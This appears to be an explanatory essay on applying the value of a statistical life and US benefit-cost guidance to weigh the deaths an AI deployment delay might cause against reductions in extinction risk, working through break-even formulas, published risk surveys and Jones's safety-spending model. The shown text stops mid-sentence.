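# Applying the Value of a Statistical Life to Tradeoffs Between Extinction Risk and Ordinary Mortality

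## How regulators put a price on the risk of death

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their own risk of death, expressed per expected death prevented. Government agencies use it to judge whether a health or safety rule is worth its cost. Analysts can add up the cost of a limit on arsenic in drinking water or a new control system for trains. The main benefit of such a rule is that slightly fewer people die, and nobody can tell in advance who would have died without it. Analysts use the VSL to convert that benefit into dollars and compare it with the cost. Economists have worked on the measure since the 1960s, and US agencies began to use it regularly in the 1980s.

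The same arithmetic is a natural starting point for weighing the deaths that artificial intelligence (AI) might prevent against the chance that it ends humanity. Whether it is a good one depends on what the VSL measures, which is narrower than the name suggests.

*Mortality Risk Valuation*, a set of answers for the public from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the usual illustration of the value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose 100,000 people are each asked how much they would pay to cut their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000, and the average answer is $100. Across the group, that reduction means one fewer expected death. The group would pay $100 × 100,000 for it, so the VSL is $10 million. The life is "statistical" because it is a sum of small probabilities spread over many people.

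The EPA warns that the figure does not measure what any person or group would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Each person in the example offered $100 for a small reduction in risk, and most of them could not raise $10 million even to save their own lives. The agency disliked the name "value of a statistical life" and proposed replacing it with "value of mortality risk", measured in dollars per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. In those units, the example comes to $10 per micro-risk. The data and the total benefits stay the same, but the new name no longer suggests a choice between your money and your life. The agency says its rules typically lower people's yearly risk of death by amounts up to 1 in 1,000.

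The theory behind the example assumes that people rank risky prospects by expected utility, the average of how good each outcome would be for them, weighted by its probability. Take a person with wealth w and a chance p of dying this year. Let A(w) be her utility if she lives, and D(w) her utility if she dies and leaves w to her heirs. Her expected utility is then:

(1 − p) × A(w) + p × D(w)

A small cut in p raises this sum by the size of the cut times A(w) − D(w). A small payment lowers it by the size of the payment times the average value to her of a dollar. The most she will pay is the amount at which the two changes cancel, and dividing that payment by the cut in risk gives the formula:

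VSL = [A(w) − D(w)] / [(1 − p) × A′(w) + p × D′(w)]

The numerator is the utility gap between living and dying, and the denominator is the expected marginal utility of wealth. A′(w) and D′(w) are the utility that one more dollar adds in each outcome. If an extra dollar is worth 1 unit of utility and the gap between living and dying is 10 million units, removing a risk of 1 in 100,000 adds 100 units, and she will pay $100 for it, as in the EPA's example.

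Richer people generally have a higher VSL, mainly because an extra dollar matters less to them. The formula gives the rate at which a person would trade money for a small reduction in risk, given their current wealth and risk. Someone who has already paid for many such reductions has less money left and will pay less for another.

### Where the numbers come from

Nobody can observe A(w) or D(w), so economists estimate the whole ratio from people's choices. One method compares the pay of workers whose jobs carry different risks of death. If a job carries an extra yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and pays $1,000 more than an otherwise similar job, the implied VSL is $1,000 × 10,000, or $10 million. Another method is to ask people directly in surveys. The EPA also cites purchases of smoke detectors and car safety options.

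Surveys and wage studies measure slightly different things. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, a 2010 history written for Congress, links surveys to willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk, and wage studies to willingness to accept, the least a person would take as compensation for bearing a risk or loss. In theory, the two amounts are nearly equal when the risk is tiny. Both methods have weaknesses, since survey respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state and wages reflect much besides danger. Federal guidance also warns that a premium for dangerous work may not suit an environmental hazard, and analysts must justify applying an estimate from one kind of risk to another.

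The EPA bases its default VSL of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars on 26 studies, 21 of them on wages and five on surveys, and analysts update that figure to the year of their analysis. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) started from a more recent literature review, with estimates from $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013 dollars and a midpoint of $9.0 million. In *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, Kearsley (2026) adjusts the HHS figures for consumer prices and then for real income, assuming an income elasticity of 1.0, meaning that a 1% rise in real income raises the VSL by 1%. Together the adjustments have added about 55% since 2013.

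For deaths prevented in 2026, HHS uses a central value of $14.1 million per statistical life, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million. The central value rises by 1.117% a year with projected earnings, reaching $15.6 million in 2035. The Department of Transportation (DOT) uses nearly the same value. The current figure in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million for a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

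The two departments agree largely because both started near $9 million a little over a decade ago and have since adjusted for growth in prices and incomes. As late as 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service, DOT used $6.0 million while the EPA used nearly $7.9 million. The HHS range, in which the high estimate is more than three times the low one, is a better guide to how uncertain economists are. That uncertainty is tolerable for most rules, because their benefits are either well above or well below their costs, but the choice of VSL can determine the outcome when the two are close.

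Agencies also deliberately depart from individual willingness to pay by applying one average VSL to everyone. Viscusi (2025) reports in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* that, with an income elasticity of 1.0, the average VSL is 1.9 times the VSL of a worker at the 10th percentile of income and 1.4 times that of a worker at the 25th. Viscusi, who has produced much of the wage evidence, treats this as a substantial hidden redistribution towards poorer people. Arguably that depends on who pays. If low-paid workers bear the cost of a rule through higher prices, they pay more for safety than they would choose to.

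Adjusting the VSL for age has been more controversial than adjusting it for income. In 2003, a supplementary EPA analysis of an air pollution plan called Clear Skies used a VSL of $2.3 million for older people and $3.7 million for younger people. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics called this the "senior death discount", the agency dropped it, and Congress then barred spending on analyses that used such adjustments. The official VSL therefore depends on both evidence about what people will pay and a political judgment that some differences in what they will pay should not count.

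### Life-years, QALYs and the benefit-cost test

A life-year is one year of one person's life. Unlike a count of deaths, a count of life-years distinguishes a rule that saves children from one that gives very old people a few more months. If a rule prevents one death in a group whose members have 40 years left on average, the analyst records 40 life-years. To express life-years in dollars, the analyst uses the value of a statistical life-year (VSLY), which is the VSL divided by the years of life a typical person has left, discounted so that later years get less weight. Kearsley takes a 40-year-old as typical and, with a discount rate of 3% a year, arrives at $611,000 per life-year.

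A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a score for health-related quality of life, where 1 is full health. Ten years at a score of 0.7 equal 7 QALYs. Analysts can use QALYs to compare a rule that prevents illness with one that prevents deaths. An American aged 40 can expect 40.7 more years but, because health declines, only 33.6 QALYs. HHS spreads the same VSL over this smaller number, so a QALY is worth more than a life-year, at $726,000 with the same discount rate.

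Regulators use all these values in the benefit-cost test, which a policy passes if those who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off. In practice, analysts add up the benefits and costs in dollars and check which total is larger. Suppose a rule lowers the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for 5 million people and costs $600 million a year. It prevents an expected 50 deaths a year, worth $710 million at DOT's VSL, so it passes. It would fail if it cost $800 million a year. The compensation is hypothetical, so the people who gain $710 million worth of safety need not pay anything to the people who bear the cost. The EPA treats the test as one input among several because it doesn't measure how gains and losses are distributed among people.

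An analyst who does not know the size of a benefit can use a break-even analysis, which calculates how large the benefit would have to be to match the cost. The $600 million rule would break even if it prevented a little over 42 expected deaths, and the decision-maker can then consider whether that many is plausible. The Congressional Research Service found that agencies used break-even analysis for some of the rules they issued between 2007 and 2009.

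In *Reforming regulation*, a proposal from October 2026, Leiserson accepts the conventions of benefit-cost analysis for many environmental rules but rejects them for rules on taxes and on programmes such as Social Security. Those rules exist to make transfers, which the analysis omits because one party's gain cancels another's loss. In 2024 the Treasury announced measures against a tax avoidance strategy used by large partnerships, and expected them to raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the next administration moved to undo one part of them, its benefit-cost analysis found only one material effect, a saving of $163 million in compliance costs. The analysts had followed the method correctly, but it leaves out the effect on tax revenue, which most people would have wanted to know.

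### The guidance in force

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires US agencies to assess the benefits and costs of their major rules, broadly those with an effect on the economy of $100 million a year or more. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, reviews these assessments and writes Circular A-4, the government's guidance to agencies on regulatory analysis.

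The version of Circular A-4 in force dates from September 2003. *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson, 2025) reports that OMB published a draft revision in April 2023, received almost 4,500 comments, and finished the text that November. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025). Section 6(b) instructs the director of OMB to revoke the 2023 revision and reinstate the 2003 version. On 8 April 2025 the director also withdrew the 2023 text of a companion circular on federal spending programmes, A-94, and reinstated the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). When HHS published its values in March 2026, Kearsley cited the 2003 Circular A-4 as the guidance that covers all federal agencies.

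In its 2003 circular, OMB did not recommend a VSL. It noted that most published estimates lay between about $1 million and $10 million, and asked agencies to explain whichever value they chose. The top of that range is now below the central values of both DOT and HHS, though much of the difference is due to two decades of inflation. OMB also told analysts to report results at more than one discount rate.

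Revoking the revision also removed its most disputed feature, a set of weights that would have counted a dollar for a poor person as more than a dollar for a rich one. Viscusi, who served on the panel that reviewed the draft, thought the weights would divert the benefit-cost test from its purpose of measuring efficiency. He expected that even a centrist Democratic administration would have revoked them. Kenkel, another economist who commented on the draft, thinks the choice between measuring efficiency and using a social welfare function predates the revision and will probably outlast it. A social welfare function ranks outcomes by the well-being of everyone in them, without using willingness to pay.

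Agency practice has changed more than the official documents. Agencies must still analyse most economically significant rules, but the administration has told them to repeal or cut back existing rules according to whether a statute requires them, without regard to benefits and costs. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) criticise this policy in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*. The EPA decided to stop putting a money value on health when it sets limits on air pollution, as Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*. Compliance was not good before these changes either. Robinson, who has spent more than 40 years on this kind of work, told OMB in 2023 that agencies often ignored the circular's requirements and that some analyses of major rules put no numbers on benefits. An analyst who follows the 2003 text closely is therefore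 applying a standard that the government meets only some of the time, though it is still the most developed official standard the United States has for trading money against the risk of death.

In that text, OMB told agencies to make clear that the VSL covers only small risks and does not apply to "very large reductions in individual risks". Nearly everything agencies regulate falls within that limit, but advanced AI may not. It may prevent a great many deaths from ordinary mortality, meaning disease, ageing, accidents and other causes that strike people separately, and those look like the deaths agencies already count. It may also cause human extinction, in which case everyone dies together and no later generations are born. A regulator considering whether to hold back a powerful system has to weigh the deaths it could prevent against the risk of extinction. The question is whether methods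 based on what people will pay to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk can make that comparison.

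## Setting up the comparison: the options, the baseline and the deaths on each side

An analyst has to define the government's options before counting any deaths. Circular A-4 tells agencies to measure each option against a baseline, which is their best estimate of how the world would look without the new rule. People debating advanced AI often leave the baseline vague, so the same beliefs about the technology can support opposite conclusions.

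Suppose a new AI system would prevent 10% of the world's ordinary deaths, about 6.2 million a year, but releasing it today carries a 1% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive. That risk amounts to 83 million expected deaths. If the only alternative is never to build the system, releasing it would prevent more deaths than it is expected to cause over any period longer than 14 years.

Suppose instead that the alternative is to build the system a year later, after safety work has cut the risk to 0.8%. Waiting loses 6.2 million lives but saves an expected 16.6 million, so it is better to wait. Finally, suppose the government cannot direct the safety work and can only require the one-year wait. Companies spend most of the year on other things, and the risk falls only to 0.95%. The rule would then save an expected 4.2 million lives but lose 6.2 million, so the analyst rejects it. The system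 is equally useful and dangerous at the start of each case, so the conclusions differ only because the alternatives do.

All three framings appear in real arguments. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, first compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if AI brought everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old. On these assumptions, launching raises life expectancy unless the chance of annihilation exceeds about 97%. That threshold doesn't help in choosing between launching this year and next, so Bostrom then models timing. A proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

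A regulator can decide whether to issue a particular rule, but rarely whether or when the world builds a technology. The rule's effect depends on how companies respond. Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI has no fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully companies train, test and hold back their models. If he is right, building AI has no single extinction probability, and an analyst needs to know how much a given rule would change the risk.

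### A 90-day wait

The example from here on is a rule that makes developers wait 90 days before using a much stronger AI system. Amodei's essay proposes a similar waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. During the wait, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

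Amodei's proposal is narrower than the rule in the example, which blocks every use of the new model except safety testing. Under the proposal, a company could presumably license the model to a drug maker on the first day, so patients would lose only some of the benefit from its successors, because those would arrive later. The example's broader rule makes the deaths on both sides easier to trace.

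*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) lists the other main details to specify: how long the wait lasts, what it blocks, and whether it starts with an early version of the model or the final one. In the example, the wait lasts 90 calendar days, starts when training ends, and applies once, to one system.

The baseline is harder to set, because some companies already wait voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days before using each model that advances the frontier for research on more capable ones. A 90-day rule would add 76 days to that second wait. The example assumes that nobody would wait without the rule, so it slightly overstates the rule's effect.

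The baseline should also include existing AI. Doctors and scientists would keep using current models during the 90 days, so the only deaths to count against the rule are those that the stronger system would prevent and current models would not.

Circular A-4 also asks agencies to compare several alternatives. One alternative to the 90-day wait is a cap on the computing power that companies devote to making models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. An agency that studied only the 90-day wait could find that the wait passes the benefit-cost test and still miss a better rule.

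### From days of delay to deaths

Let D be the number of people who die each day, f the fraction of those deaths that the new system would permanently prevent, and d the length of the delay in days. Without the rule, the system prevents f × D deaths a day from the day it comes into use. With the rule, it prevents the same number a day, starting d days later. Once the system is in use in both cases, the daily gains match and cancel out. What remains is the gap at the start:

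Lives lost by waiting = f × D × d

Bostrom puts D, the number of deaths per day, at 170,000, so D × d is 15.3 million deaths for a 90-day wait. If f, the share of those deaths that would have been prevented without the wait, is 10%, then waiting loses 1.53 million lives, or 17,000 for each day of delay. Preventing a death here means postponing it, whether by one year or by 70.

The formula holds even if the system takes time to reach its full effect. Suppose its benefits build up steadily over 20 years. The rule delays the whole build-up by 90 days, so the system saves slightly fewer lives on each day of those 20 years than it would have without the rule. The losses add up to the same f × 15.3 million lives, though most of these people would die years after the 90 days had ended.

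The formula assumes that a 90-day pause delays the benefits by 90 days. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, gives a reason to doubt this. In his group's model, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If the same ratio held for a 90-day pause in training, the benefits would be delayed by 4 to 6 days, and with f at 10% the pause would lead to roughly 70,000 to 110,000 deaths instead of 1.53 million.

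A standing rule that applies to every new model has a much larger effect, since each wait slows the research that leads to the next model. Lifland projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a standing 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 4 months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent support for Lifland's.

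An analyst can allow for this with one more term, k, the number of days by which benefits slip for each day of waiting:

Lives lost by waiting = k × f × D × d

On these estimates, k is about 0.06 for a one-off pause in training and about 2 for a standing 60-day wait. The example uses k = 1, which suits a rule that withholds a finished system from all its users. The death toll from a different kind of rule could be many times smaller or about twice as large.

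The analyst also has to treat the two sides of the comparison consistently. If a pause delays dangerous systems by only three days, safety researchers gain only about three extra days before those systems arrive. Counting three days of lost cures against six weeks of added safety would be a mistake. Safety work on the delayed system itself is an exception, because the benefit of finding a dangerous flaw during 90 days of testing, before anyone uses the system, does not depend on when its successors arrive.

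### How many deaths could AI prevent?

Of the inputs on the mortality side, f is much the least certain. At the optimistic end is Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, where he says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. An agency could not put that into a benefit-cost test as it stands. It would ask which diseases, how effective the cures would be and how many patients would receive them. One way to organise the answers is to build f up from separate causes of death:

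f = sum over causes of (share of all deaths × chance that AI yields a treatment × share of those deaths the treatment prevents × share of patients who get it)

Cancer accounts for about a sixth of deaths worldwide. Suppose the new system has a 50% chance of leading to treatments that prevent 40% of cancer deaths among patients who receive them, and that half of all cancer patients receive them. These treatments then add 1.7 percentage points to f. Raising f to 10% would take similar success against nearly every major cause of death.

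The best evidence for a medical product is a randomised trial that measures deaths. There are good trials of medical AI, but so far they are of little use to an agency making this comparison. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, against 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance. Earlier detection may save lives, but these results do not show how many. The tool also already exists, so it belongs in the baseline.

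For example, the lag for drugs can last years. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that the company found with AI. Phase 3 is normally the last stage before approval, but the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, according to the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*. Most drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved, and those that are can take years to reach patients in poor countries.

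A lag of several years does not by itself make a 90-day delay harmless. If every later step also slips by 90 days, the loss is the same size and comes later. The loss is smaller if something else limits how soon patients get the drug. When trial sites are full or a regulator has a backlog, a drug discovered three months earlier may just wait three months longer. In that case k is below 1 for medicine, whatever its value for AI research.

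An agency cannot run a trial on an AI system that does not yet exist, so it would have to rely on expert judgement. The best recent source is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which reports a survey of its expert panel in June and July 2026. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The difference of 1.15 million deaths is large for those three diseases but less than 2% of current annual deaths from all causes. Many of the forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would matter much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths from these diseases high.

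The same experts predict that US life expectancy in 2100 will be 85 years with slow AI progress and 95 with rapid progress. In a population of constant size and age structure, the number of deaths each year is the population divided by life expectancy. Raising life expectancy from 85 to 95 years would therefore cut yearly deaths by 1 − 85/95, or 10.5%.

That calculation lends some support to using 10% as an illustrative value of f. It covers one rich country at the end of the century and compares two whole paths of AI progress, so the gain from any single system is presumably smaller. Circular A-4 calls for a formal analysis of uncertainty when a rule's effects exceed $1 billion a year, so an agency would have to report results for values of f from close to zero to well above 10%.

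### Published estimates of extinction

The other side of the comparison is the chance that the system kills everyone. There are no past cases to estimate it from, and the published numbers are all judgements by people or, recently, by AI models.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) summarises the largest survey of AI researchers, which dates from 2023. In it, 1,321 respondents gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high probabilities. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

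A 2022 forecasting tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), defined extinction more strictly, as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. According to *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave 0.38%. The two groups differed by a larger factor on extinction from AI by 2050, giving 1.1% and 0.03%.

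The most recent panel of human experts answered in May and June 2026, but they were asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median probability of this happening by 2100 as 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' median without either assumption as 5%, and the median forecast from four leading AI models as 12.3%. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%. He thinks their answers probably reflect published polls and other human writing, so an analyst should not count the models as 241 further experts.

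| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No end date | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people | By 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of people | By 2100 | 12.3% |
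| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No end date | 10% |

Only the 2022 tournament has separate forecasts for extinction. The AI experts' median probability of extinction was about a quarter of their median for a catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was a little under a fifth. Applying those ratios to the 2026 panel's 5% gives an extinction probability of roughly 1% by 2100. This is a crude way to update an old forecast, but it is better than treating the 5% as a probability of extinction. An analyst would also have to count catastrophes short of extinction, since one that killed a tenth of humanity would kill 830 million people.

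Individual researchers' estimates can be far from any of these medians. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of their public statements. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown. These numbers can't sensibly be averaged because they cover different periods and assume different conditions.

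*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Survey results also depend on wording. Researchers' median forecast for "full automation of labor" differed by more than 69 years from their median forecast for when machines could do most jobs as well as a typical person. Combining estimates that disagree this much is a separate problem.

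A more basic difficulty is that all these sources estimate the level of risk, while the benefit of the rule is a change in that level. An analyst who put the probability of extinction at 3% would still not know whether a 90-day wait lowers it to 2.9%, to 2.9999% or not at all. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, while Amodei thinks the right choices by companies and governments could do it. Neither estimates the effect of a 90-day wait. The nearest published comparison is the 2026 panel's estimates of 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress, but those scenarios differ by far more than a few months. By 2030, AI is still a capable assistant in the slow scenario but matches or surpasses the best humans in the rapid one.

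### Whose deaths count

The 15.3 million deaths in the formula are worldwide, but a US agency would normally start with a narrower definition of standing, meaning whose gains and losses the analysis counts. Under the 2003 Circular A-4, agencies focus on US citizens and residents and report effects on other countries separately.

About 3.1 million Americans die each year, or 760,000 in 90 days. If f is 10%, a 90-day wait leads to 76,000 deaths in a national analysis instead of 1.53 million, and extinction leads to 342 million instead of 8.3 billion. Americans account for about 5% of the world's deaths and 4% of its people, so narrowing the analysis to them reduces both figures by similar proportions. The ratio of deaths from waiting to deaths from extinction rises by only about a fifth, which shifts the comparison towards avoiding delay. The ratio would rise further if f were higher in the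 United States than worldwide, as it might be if new treatments reach rich patients first.

Standing matters much more when an agency compares lives with money. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies a VSL of $7 million and a discount rate of 3% to the superforecasters' estimates. A 1% relative reduction in the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is then worth $10.5 billion if only Americans count and $274.5 billion if everyone does. A $50 billion safety programme that achieved this reduction would cost more than its benefits to Americans are worth, but less than its benefits worldwide.

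*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* reaches the global figure by giving every life the American VSL, and points out that VSLs are much lower in many countries. To transfer a VSL abroad, analysts usually scale it by income:

VSL in country c = US VSL × (income per person in c ÷ US income per person)^e

Here e is the income elasticity of the VSL. The EPA used this method with an elasticity of 1.0 to value deaths outside the United States in its 2023 estimates of the damage from greenhouse gases. With that elasticity and HHS's US figure of $14.1 million, the VSL in a country with a tenth of US income is $1.41 million. An elasticity of 1.5, which some economists prefer for poor countries, lowers it to about $450,000.

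With an income elasticity of 1.0, the total value of everyone's life depends only on total income. The United States earns about a quarter of the world's income at market exchange rates, so all human lives together are worth about four times as much as American lives, although the world has 24 times as many people. The average VSL across the world is about $2.3 million. Valuing lives this way can change the balance between extinction and delay as well as the totals. A death from delay in the United States counts about six times as much as the average death in an extinction, while a malaria death in a very poor country counts for less than that average.

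There is a good argument for using a lower VSL when a poor country is spending its own money, because a government that used the American figure would buy safety that its citizens would gladly trade for food or schools. The argument is much weaker for the 90-day rule, because people in poor countries would bear the risks of both delay and extinction without choosing either or paying much of the rule's cost. US agencies already refuse to use a lower VSL for poorer Americans, and it is hard to see why poorer people abroad should be treated differently when the same event could kill both groups. The example therefore uses $14.1 million per expected death for everyone alive, in every country.

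## The first calculation: the same price per life on both sides

The simplest way to judge the 90-day rule is to put the same price on every expected death, whether the person dies because the system came late or because it caused extinction. If an agency counts only American deaths and the system would prevent 10% of them, the wait results in about 76,000 additional deaths, a loss of $1.1 trillion at HHS's central VSL of $14.1 million. Extinction would kill all 342 million Americans, a loss of $4.8 quadrillion.

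The agency then needs the break-even extinction probability, which here is the cut in the probability of extinction at which the rule's expected gains equal its expected losses. Let Δp be that cut, N the number of people with standing, and v the VSL. The lives lost by waiting are k × f × D × d, as before. The two sides are equal when:

Δp × N × v = k × f × D × d × v

The VSL multiplies both sides, so it cancels:

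Break-even Δp = (k × f × D × d) ÷ N

For the United States, 76,000 ÷ 342 million is about 0.022%, or 1 in 4,500. Waiting therefore saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the probability of extinction from 1% to 0.97%, but not if it lowers it only to 0.99%. The worldwide figure is 0.018%.

D ÷ N is the death rate, about 0.9% a year in the United States, so the size of the population hardly matters. A full year's wait would have to cut extinction risk by at most 0.9 percentage points to break even, and by that much only if the system would prevent every death in the country.

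The result is proportional to f, the share of deaths the system prevents, and to k, the days of benefit lost per day of waiting. Both are very uncertain. For a 90-day wait in the United States, the break-even cut in percentage points is:

| Share of deaths prevented (f) | k = 0.06 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00013 | 0.0022 | 0.0045 |
| 10% | 0.0013 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| 50% | 0.0067 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
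| 100% | 0.013 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

A rule with a low break-even figure is not always easy to justify, because when k is small, the wait also gives safety researchers little extra time.

The test is also harder to pass if the system was less dangerous to begin with. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%. If all of that risk came from this one system, the 90-day wait would have to remove three-quarters of it. At the AI experts' figure of 1.1%, removing 2% of the risk would be enough. If the system's risk is below 0.022%, the rule fails the test even if the wait makes the system perfectly safe.

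The same formula works for catastrophes short of extinction if N is replaced with the number of people they would kill. If the wait cut 0.22 percentage points from the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of Americans, it would break even on that benefit alone.

### When money is also at stake

An agency that used HHS's low VSL of $6.6 million, or its high one of $21.5 million, would reach the same 0.022%, because both sides of the comparison are risks of death to the same population. At the break-even point, waiting raises one of these risks by 0.022 percentage points for the average American and lowers the other by the same amount. Slides for Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, illustrate this with a person who dies of either cancer or AI: "Just total risk that matters". The result holds only if the agency prices both kinds of risk at the same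 rate, which is doubtful when that rate values the loss from extinction at $4.8 quadrillion, about 155 times what the country produces in a year.

The VSL starts to matter when the rule also costs money. Let C be that cost, including lost output and any spending on safety. Dividing C by the VSL converts it into lives:

Break-even Δp = (k × f × D × d + C ÷ v) ÷ N

Suppose the new system would raise US output, now about $31 trillion a year, by 1%. A 90-day delay would then lose $76 billion of output, equivalent to 5,400 lives, and raise the break-even cut only from 0.022 to 0.024 percentage points. If the system would raise output by 10%, the break-even cut is 0.038 points at the central VSL, 0.056 at the low one and 0.033 at the high one. A higher VSL favours waiting here because the lost output is then equivalent to fewer lives. Lost output would have to reach $1.1 trillion, or 14% of US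 output over 90 days, to equal the value of the 76,000 lives.

The VSL also matters when choosing between a delay and another way of reducing the risk. Suppose $100 billion of extra research could make the system as safe as a 90-day wait would, without delaying it. The research would cost less than a tenth as much as the wait. However, some tests need the finished system, and extra spending may not make up for having less time to run them.

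### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

Most economists who have applied the VSL to extinction have asked how much to spend on preventing it. Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks what share of GDP should go towards making it safer. In his main results, he counts only the interests of people alive today.

Jones starts with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so Jones suggests spending on a similar scale could be worthwhile. He treats the comparison as a rough benchmark, since the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

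A VSL of $10 million leads to a similar conclusion. At that value, a person would pay 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than GDP per person, about $85,000, but the payment is less extreme than this comparison suggests, because GDP covers one year while the VSL covers the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. If the risk falls within the next two decades, people could spread the payment over that time, at about 5% of GDP a year.

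The $100,000 buys the removal of the whole risk, and real safety spending would remove only part of it. Jones therefore models a person who divides income between consumption and safety. The best division is the one at which the last dollar spent on safety adds as much to expected lifetime utility as the last dollar of consumption. This condition gives his spending formula:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

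Here s is the share of income spent on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones thinks it is at least 0.01. He assumes the risk is 1%. The value of life is $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 per person per year. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP.

Effectiveness and risk both change as spending rises, so Jones also solves a fuller version of the model. In its baseline case, the probability of extinction is 1%, the danger comes after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of the risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best spending level falls to 8.3% of GDP if either the initial risk or the value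 of life is halved, and to 5.9% if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk.

Jones then runs the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0% and 2% and a VSL between $5 million and $15 million. The average result is 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the runs the best policy is to spend at least 1%, and in 33% it is to spend nothing. His approximate rule is that no spending is justified when:

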